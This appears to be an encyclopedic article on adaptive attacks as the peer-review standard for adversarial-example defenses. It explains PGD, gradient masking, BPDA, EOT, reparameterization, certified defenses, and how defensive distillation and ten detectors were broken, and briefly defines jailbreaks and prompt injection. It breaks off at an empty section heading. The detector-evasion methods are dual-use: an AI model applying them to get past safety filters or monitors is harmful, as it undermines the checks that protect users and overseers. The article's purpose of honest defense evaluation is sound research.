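# Adaptive attacks as a peer-review standard for defenses against adversarial examples and jailbreaks

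## What is an adaptive attack, and why judge a defense by one?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. A defense is a change to the model, its training or the system around it, meant to withstand such attacks. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and others have broken most of them soon after publication. An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs against a specific defense after every detail of that defense is fixed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues described such attacks as the de facto standard for evaluating defenses. The reason for this standard is that a claim of robustness also covers attacks nobody has tried, so a failed attack does little to support it.

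### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make an image network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. The best-known case came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph and added a faint pattern to it, with no value in the pattern larger than 0.007. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A radiology overview that reprints the pictures, *Convolutional neural networks*, gives the result: the network first labeled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and afterwards "gibbon" with 99.3%. A human sees the same panda twice. (The panda is still in service: *Most Convolutional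 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses one to explain the problem.)

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change can matter. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the shifts push the sum the same way, and with n weights of average size m the total moves by εmn. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum moves by 10.5, although no single input has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The researchers argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

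Testing a defense requires a precise limit on how much an attacker may change an image. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, and count a changed image x′ as a valid adversarial example only if it lies within distance ε of the original x and the model gets it wrong. They usually measure the distance with a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 80 in each of ten pixels, or 8 in each of a thousand.

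A norm is a crude measure of whether a changed input looks the same to a person. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm-bounded attacks are a highly limited model of real threats. They defend the practice on the grounds that a precise budget makes robustness measurable, and that a model which fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. However, a model that withstands these changes may still fail against a realistic attacker.

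### Threat models

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attackers that a defense is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Critics must also keep to the threat model. If the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes no larger than 1.5, an attacker who succeeds with another kind of change has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defense.

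An attacker's goal depends on the application. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A malware writer wants a detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, and does not much care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. Attacks on language models have other goals. A jailbreak is an input a user gives the model to get it to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection makes the model act against its user's intent through instructions hidden in data it reads.

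A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only query the model, and threat models differ on how many queries the attacker gets and whether the model returns probabilities or only the top label.

### How projected gradient descent works

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick for image classifiers. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker repeats one update:

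$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after i steps and y is its correct label. The loss L grows as the model's answer moves away from y, and is typically cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, and α is the step size. B is the set of all images within ε of the original x, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any image outside B to the nearest point in B. For other norms, the attacker replaces the sign with the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm.

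The attacker uses the same optimization method as training, but keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the image instead. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8 levels, so the value may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If successive steps raise it to 109, the projection resets it to 108 and the search continues. The attacker starts from a random point in B, takes perhaps a thousand steps, and checks whether the model now gives a wrong label.

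Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD searches well. For each of five images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attacker using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss that PGD had never reached.

### Why a failed attack proves little

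That reservation applies to every attack. A model is robust on an image if *no* allowed change to the image fools it. On CIFAR-10, a common test set of tiny color pictures, each image consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may change each number by up to 8 levels in either direction, each can take up to 17 values, which makes roughly 10^3780 allowed images around a single original. An attacker who runs PGD a hundred times tries almost none of them. Using the gradient makes the search far better than blind sampling, but if the search fails, the tester still cannot tell whether some allowed change would fool the model.

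Random sampling is worse because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, whereas an attacker will search for it deliberately.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains that a critic needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that none can. Papers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried on each. This is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. If a model keeps 80% accuracy under PGD, its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

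An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, which makes the defense look good in a results table. The tester may have taken too few steps or chosen a loss that does not track success, or the code may have a bug. The defense may have made the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking.

### What a certified defense proves

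An empirical defense has survived the attacks people have tried on it, while a certified defense comes with a proof that no change to the input within some region alters the model's answer. The proof gives a lower bound on the model's robustness. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, describes attacks as overestimating robustness and proofs as underestimating it.

Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, shows what such a proof looks like. Take any classifier, feed it many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added, and answer with the class that comes up most often. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class at most $p_B$, then the answer provably stays the same for every change with ℓ2 norm below

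$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.25, a top class that wins 97.7% of the noisy copies and rivals that share the remaining 2.3%, the two terms are about +2 and −2, and the radius comes to 0.5. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at that radius, for a classifier with 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 3.0 they could certify 12%.

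The guarantee covers only an ℓ2 ball around each image, so a rotated picture, for instance, may fall outside it. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling, and the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty. The proof also applies only to images that someone has checked. Carlini and colleagues stress that certifying a test set proves nothing about the next image, which is the one a user cares about.

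A missing certificate is also hard to interpret. Some methods always give a definite answer, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, and in 2020 they did not scale to networks of common size. Faster methods use approximations, so a result of "not verified" means either that an adversarial example exists or that the approximation was too loose to rule one out. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs in principle, but observed in 2019 that the best uncertified defenses often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher than certified ones. That comparison is between an upper bound on robustness, estimated by attacking the defense, and a proven lower bound. When a defense has no proof, readers have only the upper bound, which is only as informative as the attack used to estimate it.

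### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is an attack, or a set of attack inputs, that testers reuse unchanged against every defense. Running PGD with its default settings is one example. A static attack takes little effort to run and makes defenses easy to compare, but its designers tuned it against ordinary models and earlier defenses, so a new defense may stop it by accident.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that is built after a defense has been completely specified, exploits knowledge of that defense, and is limited only by the threat model. Suppose a defense puts a detector in front of the classifier to reject any input whose internal features look unusual. Plain PGD pushes an image toward a wrong label without accounting for the detector, which may well catch the result. An adaptive attack targets the detector too. Tramèr and colleagues got past many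 detectors by picking an ordinary image of another class and altering the input until its features inside the network matched that image's, which left little that was unusual to detect.

An attack is adaptive if it is designed for the specific defense being tested. An attack tailored to last year's defense is in effect static when a tester runs it unchanged on this year's. If the designers patch their defense after a test, the tester has to start again with knowledge of the patch. Athalye and colleagues compare running the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on held-out test data.

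Even an adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on a defense's robustness, so its failure doesn't prove the defense is robust. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, although the designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks of their own. A failed adaptive attack is still better evidence than a failed static one, because the tester has at least targeted the likely weak points. How much better depends on how hard the tester tried.

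### What the attacker may know

Adaptive evaluations assume the attacker knows how the defense works, even though real attackers often don't and a company can keep its model private. This assumption follows a principle from the nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Designs leak, and people reverse-engineer them. A defense that works only while its design is secret won't last long, and its designers have no good way to tell when it has stopped working.

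Kerckhoffs' principle still allows a secret key. Carlini and colleagues let a defense hold a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

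Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that any convincing threat model grants the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model. They also reject artificial caps on computing power, because a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Scoring several attacks at once

No single attack works best on every input, so a careful tester runs several and then has to combine the results. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack, and a tester runs three attacks on all ten.

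| Attack | Images fooled | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 5–10 | 60% |
| B | 3–6 | 1, 2, 7–10 | 60% |
| C | 5–8 | 1–4, 9, 10 | 60% |
| Best attack on each image | 1–8 | 9, 10 | 20% |

The robust accuracy here is 20%, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image, such as A on the first and C on the eighth, and only images 9 and 10 survive all three. A paper that reported each attack separately would show 60% three times, and a reader might mistake that for the robust accuracy. For each attack, the tester should score an image 1 if the model still classifies it correctly and 0 if it does not, then take each image's minimum score across attacks and average those minimums over the images. Averaging over images first and then picking the worst attack gives 60%.

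The gap is unusually wide here because the attacks mostly fool different images. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the figure for the single worst attack is often very close to the per-image figure. They still recommend the per-image figure, partly because without it one defense can look better against attack X and another against attack Y, with no way to say which is stronger. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts or target behaviors on which the attacker reaches the stated goal. That rate is 80% here with the best attack on each image, and a fourth attack that fooled image 9 would raise it to 90%.

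## How can a defense look robust when it is not?

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a defense can stop it by making that gradient uninformative, without removing any adversarial examples. The attack then stalls and the tester records a high accuracy, but an attacker can still find the adversarial examples with another method. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists this effect, called gradient masking, among the most common reasons that defenses first appear to work and are later broken.

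*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains the effect with a thought experiment. Suppose a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" for a picture. A tiny change to the picture shifts those numbers a little, so an attacker can work out which changes favor "cat". Now suppose the same classifier outputs only the word "airplane". A tiny change to the picture leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attacker now has less information about which changes favor "cat", but the classifier still misclassifies as cats all the pictures it did before.

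### A worked example with rounding

Suppose a model takes a single input x and computes the score 5 − 10·x, where a positive score means class A and a negative one means class B. The defender adds a step g(x) that rounds the input to one decimal place, so the score becomes 5 − 10·g(x). The attacker starts at x = 0.42, may move x by at most 0.2, and wants the model to output class B.

At x = 0.42 the rounded input is 0.4 and the score is 1, which means class A. Every x between 0.35 and 0.45 also rounds to 0.4, so the score is flat around the starting point and the gradient is zero. PGD moves x by the step size times the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so x is still 0.42 after a thousand steps. A tester who trusts the attack will report that the model is robust at this point.

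The defense is not robust, because x = 0.57 lies within the budget, rounds to 0.6 and scores −1. To find this value, the attacker only has to ignore the rounding when computing the slope, treating g(x) as x. The slope is then −10, so raising x lowers the score. A step of 0.15 gives x = 0.57, which changes the predicted class.

With rounding, the attacker has to raise x to 0.55 to flip the class, instead of just past 0.50 (between 0.45 and 0.55 the score is 0, a tie). The failed PGD run made this modest gain look like complete immunity.

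Gradient masking can also mislead a gradient-based robustness score that runs no attack. Goodfellow (2018) argues this about one such score, CLEVER, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. CLEVER samples gradients at random points near an image and uses them to estimate how far the image must move before its label can change. Goodfellow's example uses a much finer staircase, with 255 steps between 0 and 1. That is the precision of an ordinary 8-bit image, so the extra rounding barely affects the model's behavior, yet it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Every gradient CLEVER sampled would be zero, so a fragile model would be scored as highly robust.

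Rounding is also common in practice, because engineers quantize networks (store their numbers with few bits) to run them on small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models on such hardware, warns that heavy quantization masks gradients, which gives a false sense of security. An attacker can compute an adversarial example on a full-precision copy and use it on the quantized model. According to the survey, these transferred examples often work better against quantized models than unquantized ones.

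### Where the term comes from

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, while attacking models whose gradients they could not see. They sent synthetic inputs to a model on a company's server and trained a substitute model on the labels it returned. They then computed adversarial examples on the substitute and sent them to the original. A model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them, because an example that fools one network often fools another.

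A defense that destroys its own gradient leaves a white-box attacker in much the same position as these researchers, and the attacker can likewise attack a substitute model and transfer the results. The researchers tried this on defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the probabilities output by a first one, making the second model's responses smoother. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient, did poorly when they ran it directly on the distilled model. It succeeded at every distillation setting they tried when they ran it on a substitute and transferred the results.

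They also tested adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Comparing direct and transferred attacks distinguishes masking from real robustness. When the model was trained against changes of size 0.15, direct attacks of size 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time, but transferred attacks of the same size succeeded 38.54% of the time. When it was trained against changes of size 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. That model had apparently learned to give the right answers, at least for changes of that size and this kind of attack.

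Later that year, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues stated the general rule in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016). If a defense interferes with the attacker's search but leaves the model's wrong predictions in place, an attacker can evade it with adversarial examples transferred from another model.

Masking can also arise unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined adversarial training that uses a one-step attack. The model can lower its training loss by becoming robust, but it can lower it equally well by bending its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the one-step attack produces harmless images.

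They found the useless kind in an ImageNet network that Kurakin and others had trained this way for an earlier study. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images and only 26.6% under the one-step attack, so it looked nearly immune. When they computed the same attack on an undefended network and transferred it, the error rose to 36.3%. When they took a small random step away from the image before following the gradient, it rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so near the image the network's gradient was a worse guide than a random direction. The gradient was also larger on average than in the undefended network, so a tester who checked only for zero gradients would have missed this case.

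### Shattered gradients and BPDA

In their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defenses whose design necessarily masks gradients, not for models that learn to mask them in training. They described three types, found them in defenses accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR, and gave a technique for overcoming each type.

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation with jumps. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold and is constant everywhere else, as in the rounding example. The designers knew ordinary gradient descent would not work on such inputs and wrote a special attack for them. Against that attack, a network with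 thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The counter-technique is backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A neural network's gradient takes two passes to compute. The forward pass runs the input through the layers to get the output, and the backward pass works from the output to the input, multiplying the slopes of the layers. The attacker leaves the forward pass as it is. On the backward pass, the attacker swaps the layer with the unusable slope for a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the defense is a preprocessor g that returns nearly the same image, with f the classifier behind it, the identity function will do:

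$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the current image x̂ through the preprocessor and takes the undefended classifier's gradient at the result. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp, and accuracy under the same perturbation budget fell from 50% to 0%.

The attacker should swap in the smooth stand-in only on the backward pass. In the rounding example, an attacker who used g(x) = x on both passes would get a score of −0.2 at x = 0.52 and stop there, although the real defense returns a tie. Athalye and colleagues found that swapping on both passes made the attack many times less effective on thermometer encoding and useless on another defense. BPDA's slopes are only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker also has to know what the layer does to pick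 a stand-in that fits it.

Some gradient shattering comes from limited numerical precision. The models in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting-ballot classifiers, often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The remaining slope was too small for floating-point numbers to represent, so two architectures returned zero gradients during the attack. The researchers solved this problem with a modified loss function.

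Other designers have shattered gradients on purpose, even after 2018. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in 2020, including k-Winners-Take-All, which was designed to block gradient attacks. It keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change to the input can alter which values it keeps and change the output abruptly.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

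A randomized defense gives a different gradient each time the attacker computes one. One ICLR defense resized each image to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position on a 331-by-331 background of zeros. A perturbation computed for one size and position may fail on the next draw. The designers' strongest attack optimized against a small fixed set of these patterns and left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible".

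An attacker doesn't need to go through all the patterns, though, because a sample is enough. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had already solved a similar problem for physical objects. They wanted a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier would mistake for a rifle from any angle, so they had to allow for unpredictable viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimizes the average result over a distribution T of random transformations t:

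$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, the attacker can draw n fresh transformations at each step, compute a gradient through each, and move along the mean. Effects specific to one draw tend to cancel out, leaving the direction that works across draws. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

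The same calculation works when the randomness comes from the defense. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to cut the resizing defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, counting an image as fooled only if the network got it wrong on all ten random draws. Ten draws per step also gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network. The defense's designers had tested it with a single gradient step, using one draw.

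A defense can be both random and non-differentiable. One example is image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean pictures. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by using BPDA to get a gradient for each draw and EOT to average over the draws.

### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Some defenses run a long computation on each input before classifying it. Defense-GAN first trains a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image resembling the training data. For each input x, it searches by gradient descent for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The designers expected this to remove adversarial changes because the generator had learned only from clean images.

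To attack the whole system, a tester has to differentiate through every step of that search, as if it were one extremely deep network. The backward pass multiplies many slopes together, so the gradient can become too small or too large to show the tester how to change the input. For example, fifty factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 give more than 600 million.

Reparameterization avoids the loop. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the defense's loop would leave unchanged. The attacker then searches over z, and the loop drops out of the gradient calculation. For Defense-GAN, h can be the generator itself, and the attacker solves

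$$\min_z \; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the original, ℓ is small when the classifier gets G(z) wrong, and c sets the balance between them. Athalye and colleagues always found an adversarial example this way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average change was 1.46 times as large as the one needed to fool the same classifier without any defense.

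That result applies to an idealized Defense-GAN whose search always finds the closest image. The actual search is imperfect and alters even images that came from the generator, which was enough to make these adversarial examples fail. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA against the actual system and reduced its accuracy to 55%. They showed that the generator can produce adversarial examples, which undermines the reasoning behind the defense, but they only partly broke the working system.

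### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms that suggest masking. In most of them, one attack does worse than another that it should at least match.

An iterative white-box attack recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it should succeed more often than an attack that takes one large step. If the one-step attack does better, the iterative one has probably got stuck in a local optimum that the large step skipped. This applies only when both attacks use the target's own gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step attacks transferred between models better than iterative ones, so a better one-step result in that setting is not a warning sign.

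A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. When the designers of thermometer encoding tested it with adversarial training, their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from another model left 67%. The true robust accuracy therefore could not have been above 67%, and the white-box attack had missed some adversarial examples.

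With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker can turn any image into a picture of something else, so every classifier should fail every time. *Defense-GAN* tested its strongest model with an unlimited attack, which fooled it less than 5% of the time. An attack that fails even with unlimited changes provides no evidence about robustness to small ones. Success should also rise with the budget, the maximum change allowed. In the rounding example it never does, because PGD stays at 0.42 under any budget. On one of the ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, results moved up and down as the budget grew.

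Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. In the rounding example, the attacker can choose any x from 0.22 to 0.62, and every x from 0.55 up is class B, so a random draw succeeds 17.5% of the time while PGD never does. For real images, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random draws. If any draw succeeds where PGD failed, PGD was not working.

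Later researchers added other checks. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress an image to remove adversarial changes, replaced the gradient of one such defense with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, so the original gradient carried almost no information. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* plotted a defense's loss across a two-dimensional slice around an image, with one axis pointing toward a known adversarial example. The surface had many spikes and local minima where gradient descent would get stuck. According to the researchers, two existing tests would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was untrustworthy.

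### When no warning sign appears

Most of these checks compare attacks with one another, so a defense passes them if every attack fails. A black-box attack can fail for the same reason as a white-box one. Many black-box attacks estimate the slope by querying the model at two nearby points. In the rounding example, queries at 0.42 and 0.43 both return a score of 1, which gives a slope of zero. Queries at 0.42 and 0.52 return 1 and 0, which gives the correct slope of −10. A tester who chose the smaller spacing would conclude that black-box attacks do no better than PGD and mark the check as passed.

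*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ZOO, a gradient-free attack, did almost as well as a strong gradient attack on ordinary networks. When the network rounded the values passed between its layers, flat stretches and sharp bends around some points kept ZOO from finding adversarial examples. Another gradient-free attack, SPSA, beat an iterative gradient attack on networks with one-bit values. The researchers suspected that SPSA's way of estimating slopes copes better with a noisy function. A tester who had tried only ZOO could have taken its failure as evidence of robustness.

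Gradient masking is also a matter of degree, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues. The paper proposes numerical measures of masking, whereas most existing tests return a yes or a no. A defense could weaken the gradient enough to inflate its robust accuracy and still leave intact every ordering that the tests check. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of warning signs might not cover all cases.

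An evaluation can also fail when the gradients are good. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defenses in 2020 and found that, for several of them, the original testers had maximized a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification. Even an optimizer that always reached the maximum could have missed adversarial examples, because the image with the highest loss does not necessarily fool the model. Such a defense may show no signs of gradient masking, and the remedy is to use a different loss.

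Designers still check new defenses against the 2018 list. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its defense keeps a steady advantage over a baseline as the attack gets stronger, and presents this as further evidence against obfuscated gradients. The check is worth running because a bad result would have counted against the defense, but passing it rules out only some of the ways the evaluation could have gone wrong.

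## Which broken defenses made adaptive attacks an expectation?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers showed in five papers how to break about thirty published defenses. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and later at Google, co-wrote all five. The first defense they broke had been tested only against existing attacks. By 2020 most designers were writing their own adaptive attacks to test their defenses, but researchers still broke them.

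### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that defensive distillation reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network. They attributed the improvement to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

The defense changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the network's raw scores (its logits, z) into probabilities. Distillation adds a temperature T:

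$$\mathrm{softmax}(z,T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even. The designer trains the first network at a high T, trains the second on the first one's probabilities at the same T, and then sets T back to 1.

Since the softmax divides the logits by T during training, the second network learns logits about T times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that at T = 100 the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. If the top two logits of an ordinary network differ by 5, the second class gets about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the top class's probability. If distillation widens the gap to 500, the second class gets e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number and is rounded to zero. The gradient is rounded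 to zero too, so an attack that follows it stops.

Carlini and Wagner made simple changes to an existing attack that alters a few pixels at a time. They divided the logits by T before computing the gradient and made two smaller adjustments. On MNIST, this raised the attack's success rate against a distilled network at T = 100 from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 pixels changed. The same attack fooled an ordinary network only 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. They acknowledged that this comparison makes the ordinary network look slightly more robust than it is, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

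In the original evaluation, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100 as the designers raised the temperature. This trend was weaker evidence for the defense than it looked, because a higher temperature also means larger logits and more rounding, so the same trend would appear if distillation only disabled the attack. The modified attack worked at every temperature from 1 to 100.

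Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a note dated 19 July 2016, that their defense also withstood the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner wrote in their next paper that this attack kept failing even after they divided the logits by the temperature T, and that they could not explain why. The failure mattered little because other attacks worked against the defense.

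In that next paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ2 version, now usually called the C&W attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

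The first term keeps the new image x′ close to the original x. The second falls as the logit of class t overtakes the others, and stops falling once t leads by κ. A larger κ therefore gives an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with more confidence. The attacker finds the constant c by trial. Because ℓ uses the logits Z rather than the softmax output, it avoids the rounding problem.

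All three attacks succeeded on every image tested against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for the success rate, but the attacks did need larger changes to the images than they needed against undistilled networks. With randomly chosen target classes, the average ℓ2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

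The designers conceded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade the defense, and proposed a variant. Carlini and Wagner had already urged designers of new defenses, in their first paper, to find out why an attack fails and to check whether the defense would hold against attacks aimed at it specifically.

### Ten detectors

Nobody had found a reliable way to classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose any.

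They tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that a detector existed and ran the C&W attack on the classifier alone. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters, and designed the attack around it. The third knew the type of detector and how the designers had trained it, but not its parameters, so it had to build a copy, attack the copy and try the resulting adversarial examples on the original.

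Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. The designers had tested with attacks that were too easy to detect. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the C&W attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

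Other detectors worked well until the attacker took them into account. One of them, a classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial images, caught 98.5% of the C&W examples made for the original network on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the retrained network, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image it needed grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

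Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel's detector depended on the black borders of the MNIST digit images. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns and ranks those patterns by how much they vary across the training set. Adversarial digits made unusually heavy use of the lowest-ranked patterns. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns mostly describe the border pixels, which are almost always black and which the attacks happened to brighten slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. On MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the low-ranked patterns unchanged.

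The dropout detector was harder to evade. It runs each image through the network about thirty times, switching off random parts each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Against an attacker who ignored it, it caught 75% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then wrote an adaptive attack that combined classifier and detector in one loss, and the detector still caught 60%. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defense. The attack fell short because its loss measured the detector's uncertainty from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance the terms. They had to write a different loss to get past the detector.

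Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against the attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One of those two compares an image's internal features with those of training images from the same class. On MNIST, it raised the average change needed to fool it from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, it was useless because it rated 80% of the adversarial images as more typical of their class than the originals.

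### The ICLR 2018 defenses

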